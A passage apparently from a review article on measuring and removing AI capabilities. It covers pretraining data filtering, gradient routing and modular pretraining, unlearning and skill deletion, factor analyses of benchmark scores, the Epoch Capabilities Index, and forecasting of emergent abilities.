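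Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability. That reduction is measured relative to chance. Accuracy on the relevant questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose, chemistry and biology didn't fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, and some filter settings raised them while others lowered them.

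This model knew little about the subject before filtering, and it kept two-thirds of what it knew. Removing nearly all of that knowledge might have done more damage to its other abilities. When Chen and colleagues added a second check, by the classifier that had best recognised harmful documents in their preliminary tests, the filter slightly increased the model's score on the harmful questions. They suspect that the artificial documents in those tests differed too much from real training data. It seems hard to predict which text teaches a model a given thing.

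Companies disclose little about their own filtering. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model that anyone can download, but outsiders can't check how much this removed.

Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can do less damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier marked individual tokens as medical. In the most effective version, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder and kept the rest of the document. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with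 about 1/30 of the computation.

On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores fell slightly in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but didn't change in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. The models could still recognise medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, though they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

Rathi and Radford give an older example of why filtering whole documents can fail. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, some of which contained a few words of French, and the model learned some basic French. A developer who listed the model's abilities from the main subject of each document would have missed its French.

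### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A filtered model may still be able to use facts it never learned if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract.

Filtering had therefore removed facts while leaving the model able to read a scientific text and use the information in it. This is evidence that knowledge can be removed without removing the reading skill. The result is less reassuring for a safety framework that lists "can answer questions about dangerous pathogens" as a single capability, since that capability needs both the knowledge and the reading skill, and a user can supply the missing knowledge.

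It isn't obvious whether such a model has the capability. Harding and Sharadin's definition depends on whether the model would succeed under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt. But a prompt that contains the answer seems like cheating. Kevin could also identify Ming vases if someone gave him a labelled catalogue. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, so their test can't show whether a filtered model could do difficult work with facts it had just read.

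The practical importance also depends on who can get the facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information doesn't need a model to repeat it. A company that runs its own model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive facts. But in a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and argues that it will work less well as models become more capable. This is plausible, because a model that reasons better can do more with the same text.

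### Confining a subject to part of the network

Filtering requires accurate labels, and a developer who wants versions with different knowledge has to train each one separately. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a method that trains the model on all the text but controls which parameters learn from which parts of it.

Gradient routing multiplies the gradient g in each training step by a mask m, which depends on the text:

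θ′ = θ − η(m ⊙ g),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A parameter with a mask value of 0 doesn't change, so the mask limits how many of the shared parameters a given text can affect.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for biology. Here this was 1 of 32 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 other hidden units.
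2. When the text is about biology, run the whole network, but update only the reserved parameters.
3. When the text is clearly about something else, set the reserved parameters to zero while the network runs, so that the rest learns to work without them.
4. When the label is uncertain, train normally.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero for good.

For any given level of performance on general topics, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. It did as well on general topics as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. It also lost some ability in medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It lost more than a model trained without biology articles, but less than one trained without articles on any of the four subjects.

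Shilov and colleagues also removed Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved parameters began to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those parameters too. The model's other abilities suffered more than in the previous experiment. In a run with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as a filtered model's 80% of the way through training.

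In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects. They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updated that subject's modules but updated the rest of the network only half the time. During general training, they sometimes switched on a random module so that the main network would work with or without it. A developer can then delete the modules for any combination of subjects, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

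In a model with 800 million parameters, removing modules closely matched training separate models on filtered data, and the model performed about as well on general text as an ordinary one. The model was no worse at virology with all four modules switched on than with the virology module alone, so the modules don't seem to interfere with each other. When half the training data had no labels, removal worked much better than filtering.

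The measurements also show how much of a subject a model can learn without training on it. Roland and colleagues use a "compute ratio", which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to predict text on a subject as well as the model being tested. In an experiment with children's stories, they removed stories about deadlines. The filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.65 on those stories, and the modular one 0.61. Both could write most of a story about a deadline, presumably because such stories use much the same language as others.

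Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap on removed subjects widened as models got larger. They suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general language, while larger ones also pick up details that only text on the subject can teach. But they add that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A regulator worried about what a model can do would care about the absolute level.

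Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. They measured performance only by how well the models predict text, and don't know how later fine-tuning would affect the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, describes the results as preliminary and hasn't used the method in its commercial models.

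### Unlearning after training

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, which takes much less compute than training a new one. RMU, a widely used method, scrambles the model's internal representations of text on the target subject and is designed to preserve those of other text. Another method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its predictions more evenly over possible next tokens when the input is about the target subject.

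These methods can produce very low scores on the target, but researchers have often been able to recover knowledge that seemed to be gone after unlearning. Roland and colleagues found that most of MaxEnt's effect was reversible, and concluded that it had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, recovering the biology knowledge took about seven times as much effort after gradient routing as after RMU.

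Filtering training data makes knowledge harder to restore than removing it after training does, but how much harder depends on the filter. By Rathi and Radford's measure, medical knowledge was 13 times as hard to restore after their best token filter as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as hard after they filtered whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. A model can still learn the material later, whichever filter is used.

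Unlearning can also damage untargeted abilities. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested unlearning methods on models that handle both images and text, and every method that changed the model's parameters weakened its reasoning. The paper calls such damage inevitable, which is too strong a conclusion from tests of particular methods.

### Removing a skill

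O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because a model learns them from a small share of its training documents. They contrast such facts with tendencies such as toxicity, which filtering hasn't reliably removed. Skills such as reasoning are probably closer to toxicity, since models learn them from many kinds of text. Developers therefore can't filter out a skill like drawing conclusions from evidence by removing a small set of documents, as they can with facts about a particular virus.

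Programming is easier to test because code is easy to recognise. Aryabumi and colleagues in effect filtered out code by training models without it. Those models were slightly worse at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that leaving out code removed a little more than programming ability. Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment is another partial example, since using a language is a skill, but Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because most of its words are different. Roland and colleagues' removal of Lisp is weaker evidence, because the model still learned from plenty of code in other languages.

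Several studies report removing a skill from a finished model. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) tried this with mathematics, Python programming and comprehension of several languages. In most cases, its best method cut performance on the target skill by over 80% and performance on other skills by less than 10%. But this method detects requests that call for the skill and abstains from answering them, so it shows that those requests can be told apart from others, and the model may still have the skill.

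*Reveal and Release* (2025) reduced a model's score on a Python benchmark to zero while trying to preserve its mathematical ability. The researchers chose mathematics because earlier work had found that it shares some neurons with programming. They also trained the model on mathematics problems during the removal, so the experiment can't show what would happen to a related skill without that training.

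Even a score of zero after removal has more than one explanation. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) removed programming ability by deleting selected parts of a network. The paper leaves open whether the network lost its knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle prompts laid out like code. The method was also less selective in smaller models, so how cleanly a skill can be removed may depend on the model.

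Broader skills seem to be harder to isolate. *SCALPEL* (2026) tried to remove 24 language abilities, one at a time, from a billion-parameter model. The damage to other abilities was usually modest. But trying to remove language generation lowered accuracy on that ability only from 100% to 77.8%, while perplexity rose from 11 to 51 and the model's overall capability score fell by about a sixth.

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, provide the clearest measurements for programming. Setting a parameter θᵢ to zero changes the loss by roughly −θᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is its gradient, so the size of this product estimates how much the model depends on that parameter. They computed it for code and for Wikipedia articles, then deleted parameters that ranked in the top 0.5% for code but not for Wikipedia. As a control, they deleted an equal number of other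 parameters of similar sizes. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Model | Parameters deleted | Programming (HumanEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Common sense (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| | Important for code | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 |
| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 |
| | Important for code | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 |
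| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| | Important for code | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 |
| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 |

All three models lost the ability to solve the programming problems, which were in Python. Kum and colleagues had left Python out of the code they used to choose which parameters to delete, so the deletion affected something that programming languages share. The models mostly kept their common sense, but the largest also lost most of its mathematics. In the other two, mathematics scores fell only seven or eight points further than in the control. Some of that gap could be noise, since the control scores moved by several points as the number of deleted parameters changed.

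The loss of mathematics doesn't prove that the two skills are inseparable in the largest model. Kum and colleagues spared parameters that mattered for Wikipedia articles but didn't do the same for mathematics, so a more careful selection might have preserved it. But they would have had to know that mathematics was at risk, and anyone trying to remove a dangerous skill would need to know the same about every useful ability that shares its parameters. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tried to reduce cyber skill in Claude Opus 4.7, because finding and repairing security flaws depends on many of the same abilities as ordinary programming.

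## Statistical studies: one general ability or many?

In statistical studies, researchers collect the scores of dozens or thousands of existing models on many benchmarks and look for patterns, rather than fine-tuning a model or deleting part of it to see what happens. They nearly always find that models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's test results in 1904 and proposed that a general factor explained it. It is much less clear that the pattern means AI models have one general ability.

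### Factor analysis with three benchmarks

Suppose researchers test many models on three benchmarks, one each in programming, mathematics and medicine, and the correlation between scores on any two is 0.7. They rescale each benchmark's scores to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here the three weights are equal, at 1/√3 each, and the variance of the sum is

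(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.7)/3 = 2.4.

This number is called the first eigenvalue. It is 80% of the total variance of 3, so a single number per model captures 80% of the differences in scores. The other two components each have an eigenvalue of 0.3, or 10% of the total.

An 80% share is less remarkable than it sounds, because the first component would account for a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. When p benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component's share is r + (1 − r)/p, so with many benchmarks the share is only slightly higher than the average correlation.

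Factor analysis is closely related, but it separates what the benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each. It assumes that a model's score on benchmark i is

xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ,

where f is the model's value on a common factor, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and eᵢ is everything else, including noise. If the eᵢ are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. A correlation of 0.7 therefore needs loadings of √0.7, or about 0.84. The factor accounts for 70% of the total variance and for all of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. So one set of scores can give 80%, 70% or 100%, depending on the method and on which variance the researcher divides by.

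Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. In a common method, parallel analysis, they generate random tables the same size as the real one and keep only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of those from the random tables.

### How many factors researchers find

Burnell and colleagues made the first such study of language models in 2023, according to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). They found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their 29 models all came out before GPT-4, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to sort tests into categories of human ability, such as quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general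 factor that affected every test and a smaller one for language and specialised knowledge.

Two studies of newer models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), found only one factor. Both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, so their results aren't independent.

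| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Share held by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79.4% of total variance |

The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues, in a 2026 study cited by Zhu, used a looser rule and kept eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number also depends on the tests. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that rates what each test question demands of a model, attributes the conflict between findings of three factors and findings of one partly to tests that weren't diverse enough.

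### Two tests of the same scores that disagree

Zhu wanted to know whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that ordinary academic tests don't. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic in this sense, including GDPval, which consists of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis:

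- The largest factor holds more than half of the common variance. This held, at 74.5% when Zhu extracted three factors. (With only one factor, the share would be 100% by definition.)
- The largest factor follows models' release dates, and removing the date trend from every benchmark lowers its share by at least 15 percentage points. The first half held, since release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. The second half failed, because the share fell to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points.
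- Once the date trend is gone, the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. This failed. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor.
- Several factors predict a model's score on an economic benchmark better than its average score on the other benchmarks does. This held.

The near miss on the second hypothesis means very little, because the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and an analysis with one entry per base model gave a drop of 24.1 points. Zhu still reported a failure, since changing the threshold after seeing the result would have defeated the purpose of setting it.

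The third and fourth results are harder to reconcile, because it seems odd that extra factors would help predict the economic benchmarks if those benchmarks have no factor of their own.

Part of the explanation is that the eigenvalue test is much stricter than the predictive test, so a weak pattern in the data can easily fail the first and pass the second. With 96 models, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to stand out from chance, which is more than the variance of one and a half benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 0.91. To pass the predictive test, the extra factors only had to reduce error at all. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores and three factors explained 80.8%, a gain that was small but clearly above zero.

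The extra factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. The fourth result is therefore evidence that a single number doesn't fully describe models' abilities in general, but hardly any evidence that paid work needs a special ability. Even the evidence against a single number depends on the prediction method, because the extra factors improved predictions with linear methods, which predicted best, but made them worse with methods based on decision trees.

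### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to reduce a model to one number is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues designed the statistical model behind it to compare AI models that had never taken the same tests. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, a model with capability 2.5 should score about 82% and one with capability 1.5 about 18%.

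A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. If one model has taken only an easy test and another only a hard one, the index can still compare them, as long as enough other models have taken both. The numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives an index value only to models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

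The index gives each model a single capability number by assumption, so an important second dimension would show up only as a poor fit. The fit was fairly good. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index explained 71% of the variance on average. The capability numbers also predicted the length of the tasks a model can complete, which wasn't part of the index. They explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length, compared with 62% for the typical individual benchmark.

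Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, knowing that it leaves things out. They also note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without changing the questions. The newest benchmarks may also look harder than they are, because nearly all models so far have scored close to zero on them.

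Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model can get a low index value despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can raise their models' values by optimising for benchmarks. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model's value on one of these can be well above its general value.

### The second component

In 2025, Greg Burnham looked for a second dimension in much the same data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports his principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was borderline under parallel analysis, a test of how many components to keep.

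Burnham first thought the second component meant being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Its largest positive weights were on simulated office work, operating a desktop computer and building factories in the video game Factorio. It had negative weights on understanding video, predicting the motion of objects in pictures, and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A colleague identified the component with Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and GPT-5 had the lowest. Ho and colleagues describe the profile as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. They found a similar pattern in their own index's errors, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

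The second component is uncorrelated with the first by construction, so it describes a model's strengths and weaknesses relative to its general level. A high value therefore doesn't mean that Claude models were bad at mathematics in absolute terms. Burnham thinks Anthropic deliberately gave its models this profile by concentrating on agentic coding. If so, a company can at least partly choose which abilities to raise, and large gains in coding don't automatically bring equal gains in mathematics. But he estimated missing scores from similar models, and the component is weak enough that some of it could be noise.

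### Splitting each score in two

A bifactor model keeps the general factor and gives every benchmark a separate factor of its own. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted one to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. They used answers to individual questions. The probability that a model answers question j of benchmark k correctly is

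σ(aⱼg + cⱼsₖ − bⱼ),

where g is the model's general ability, sₖ is its ability specific to that benchmark, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ and cⱼ are the weights of the two abilities.

The split matters because two models can get the same score for different reasons. If both weights are 1, a model with g = 1 and s = 0 will do as well on a mathematics benchmark as a model with g = 0 and s = 1, but only the first model is likely to do well on the other benchmarks too.

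The general part, g, was strongly related to model size. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 in g, on the statistical model's own scale. The part specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose by 0.52, so larger models seem to know more facts than their general level would suggest. The other five specific parts changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. For example, larger models did better on a benchmark of hard science questions, but almost all of that improvement came from g.

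The specific parts depended more on how developers had fine-tuned the models. Models set up for chat were 1.82 higher on the part specific to IFEval, which tests following instructions, and 1.03 lower on the part specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may slightly damage its looser reasoning. The MuSR estimate was much less stable than the IFEval one, and the models differed in many other ways, so this hypothesis needs an experimental test.

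A specific factor also may not match the skill in the benchmark's title. When the researchers shuffled questions between benchmarks at random, the more flexible factor models still fitted well. Questions from different benchmarks have something in common, which may have more to do with their format than with any skill.

### A general factor without a general ability

Correlations between scores don't reveal what causes them. Take the three benchmarks again, and suppose that training data for programming, mathematics and medicine are completely separate, so that practice in one subject never helps with another. Companies with larger budgets buy more data for all three. Let B be a company's training budget, rescaled to have a variance of 1, and let uᵢ be how well the company happened to do in subject i, independently of the budget and of the other subjects. The scores are

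xᵢ = √0.7 B + √0.3 uᵢ.

Each score has a variance of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, and any two scores have a correlation of √0.7 × √0.7 = 0.7. As before, the first component accounts for 80% of the variance and every loading is about 0.84. The equation is the one for factor analysis, with the budget in place of the ability.

A table of scores can't show whether the three subjects rely on separate abilities or on one, however many models it contains, but the difference appears when somebody changes the training. If the abilities are separate and a company spends extra money on programming data alone, only its programming score rises. If all three subjects rely on one ability, training that raises that ability raises all three scores.

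Burnham draws the same contrast between a "deep" world, where one ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a "contingent" one, where developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. He thinks the second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, and that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence. But he adds that training on such data could generalise well.

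Benchmarks could also share some skills but not others. Suppose each of three benchmarks depends equally on ten small, independent skills, seven of which are common to all three. The correlations are again 0.7, but training a shared skill now raises all three scores, while training one of the others raises only one. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) found roughly this kind of overlap in *Benchmark Profiling*. In three small models, they deleted the parameters most important for each of ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, then measured the damage on ten benchmarks. Most benchmarks depended on several abilities. Scores on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, depended more on recalling facts and understanding how things in a passage relate than on quantitative reasoning. These profiles are approximate, because deleting parameters can also damage abilities other than the intended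 one, as the removal experiments showed.

### Controlling for the common cause

In the budget example, a researcher who compared only companies with equal budgets would find no correlation. Kearns did something similar with a subset of the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests, removing the part of each score that model size could predict. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the general factor, but a substantial correlation remains.

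The remaining correlation could come from a real general ability or from training budgets, since model size is only a rough measure of them. If size captures half the variation in budgets in the three-benchmark example, controlling for it would lower the correlations from 0.7 to only (0.7 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.54, even though the budget is their sole cause.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is illusory, a stand-in for model size. He built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, and found three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, instead of one with 72%. But this model also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for scores flattening out near their limits. When he applied the transformation and left size out, the factors held 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant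 factor, and adding size made almost no difference. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation instead raised the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Kearns's model also predicted unseen tests slightly better than an existing method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Release date is an even less precise control. Later models have larger budgets, but they also have better training methods, which could improve a general ability. Zhu acknowledges that removing the date trend removes real progress along with everything else that changed over time.

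### Which benchmarks and which models

The first component's share of the variance also depends on which benchmarks the researcher includes. If a fourth benchmark has no correlation with the other three, the total variance rises to 4 while the first eigenvalue stays at 2.4, so the share drops from 80% to 60% even though the models are the same.

Researchers rarely include such benchmarks because they need tests that many models have taken, and these mostly cover text-based knowledge, reasoning and programming. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. Burnham suspects another kind of selection, in which benchmarks get attention when the best models do badly on them. His data included video and computer use, which may be one reason his first component explained only about half the variance.

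Haznitrama and colleagues describe a test that doesn't fit the pattern. In their factor analysis, all ten standard benchmarks had loadings above 0.76. They then gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The models' scores on this test had a correlation of 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. Ten models are far too few for a precise estimate, and part of the difficulty was seeing the picture correctly. Still, a regulator who knew only the standard scores would have had little idea which models could do this test.

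The models aren't a random sample either. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. Its 4,000 entries therefore contain much less independent evidence than 4,000 separately trained models would. Even separately trained models usually learn from similar web text, and their developers often then train them for the same popular uses. If nearly every company adds more mathematics and code at the same time, the two abilities will rise together across models whether or not one helps the other.

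The general factor can disappear when models are trained differently. Liu and colleagues trained four copies of one model, each in its own environment, and across those copies the scores on every pair of environments are negatively correlated. Four copies are a tiny sample, and the experiment was designed to produce specialists. But training aimed at one ability is much closer to that experiment than to the broad training behind most models on a leaderboard.

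### What a general factor is good for

A general factor means that the listed tasks predict one another, at least among models like those in the sample. In the three-benchmark example, a model's scores in mathematics and medicine explain about 58% of the variance in programming scores. With eleven benchmarks, Zhu explained 77% of the variance in a twelfth. This is good evidence that capabilities are measurable within a familiar set of tasks, because an evaluator who can't run every test can estimate the missing scores from the others.

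The typical error in Zhu's estimates was still about half a standard deviation. That may be fine for choosing an office assistant, but it is more worrying if the missing test concerns biological weapons. The estimates also don't cover tasks that no one has thought to list.

A general factor also does not establish that raising one ability raises the rest. Two models could have identical scores before extra programming practice, and the practice could still improve security skills in only one of them.

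## Forecasting studies: predicting and finding abilities no test covers

If tasks capture a capability, scores on some tasks should predict scores on others. Zhu's estimates of missing scores were fairly accurate, but only for benchmarks that dozens of other models had already taken. It is harder to predict the scores of a model that hasn't been trained yet, or a model's success on an untested kind of question. Developers need those predictions most, because without them they learn about an ability only after the model has it.

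### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

As language models grew, some of their scores jumped instead of rising steadily. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that this happened on logical and multi-step tasks with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In 2022, Wei and others called such abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, under their definition, models given a few worked examples do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then do much better. A developer could therefore test a series of small models, see only chance-level scores, and not know that the next model would succeed.

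Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that the scoring rule might cause the jumps. Some tests give credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. If the answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers exactly right |
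|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per token rises by less than a fifth, while the share of exact answers rises more than fivefold. The model in the first row gets half the tokens right, but it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. From that score alone, an examiner couldn't distinguish it from a model that knew nothing. When Schaeffer and others used smoother measures, such as the probability of each correct token, the apparent jumps disappeared.

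This is a good explanation of how steady progress can look sudden, but the sudden change still matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, so somebody who wants working programs sees little benefit for a long time and then a lot. Small forecasting errors also matter more as answers get longer. If a developer expects an accuracy of 0.99 per token and the model reaches 0.995, the share of 100-token answers that are exactly right is 61% instead of 37%. Real errors also aren't independent, since one mistake early in a calculation can spoil everything after it.

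Multiple-choice tests pose a different problem, because a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. For example, a model might give the right option a probability of 0.30 and one wrong option 0.35, and so answer incorrectly. If a larger model still gives the right option 0.30 but splits the remaining 0.70 evenly among the three wrong ones, it picks the right answer, even though it is no surer of it.

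Lourie, Hu and Cho point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. They cite work by Zhao and others from the same year in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". And a smoother measure helps only if somebody has already written the task and knows the right answer. The 2023 reply is therefore about whether people can predict progress on listed abilities, and leaves open whether the list is complete.

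### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Researchers can forecast pretraining loss quite reliably, but developers usually care more about scores on tasks, known as downstream performance. The usual method is to train several small models, plot their scores against their losses, and fit a curve such as

y = a·e^(cx) + b,

where y is the score and x measures how badly the model predicts some held-out text. If the curve fits well, the developer can estimate a larger model's score from its expected loss. Several studies support the idea behind this, having found that models of different sizes tend to get similar scores when they reach the same loss.

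Lourie and colleagues checked how often such a curve fits. They took 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others, including well-known benchmarks of common sense and reading comprehension. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, were very noisy, or fell as models improved.

Researchers who compare models trained on different data need to measure loss on a common held-out text, and the choice of text can also reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on program code. A laboratory that relied on one of these comparisons could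 choose the wrong training data for the ability it wanted.

Two groups can also get different trends on the same task. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used in both the study by Gadre and others and a 2025 study by Magnusson and others. Three showed clearly different patterns. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in the later one. One difference was that the earlier study offered fewer answer choices.

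The 39% figure doesn't measure what share of all capabilities are predictable. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the later study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer across the earlier study's wider range. The largest model Lourie and colleagues used from the later study had only a billion parameters, and they acknowledge that better methods may make forecasts more reliable. But these were familiar benchmarks with known answers, so performance on them ought to be easy to forecast.

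### ADeLe: rating the questions

Instead of forecasting a model's average score on a whole benchmark, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict whether it would get each question right. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates every question by what it requires of whoever answers it. It has four steps:

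1. Define 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five are for knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two are for how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to finish it.
2. Rate the questions. GPT-4o followed written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, giving each a level from 0 to 5 or above on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with the ratings that five people had agreed on.
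3. Measure the model. For each scale, plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To limit the influence of other demands, the researchers count a question only if none of its other ratings is higher.
4. Predict new questions. Train a simple statistical program on the model's past results. Given a new question's 18 ratings, and a rating of how hard its answer is to guess, the program estimates the probability that the model will succeed.

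For example, a classic psychology puzzle might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. The levels are meant to track how few people can succeed. At level 2, a group of 100 people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who can answer correctly. At level 4, the group would need 10,000 people for the same chance.

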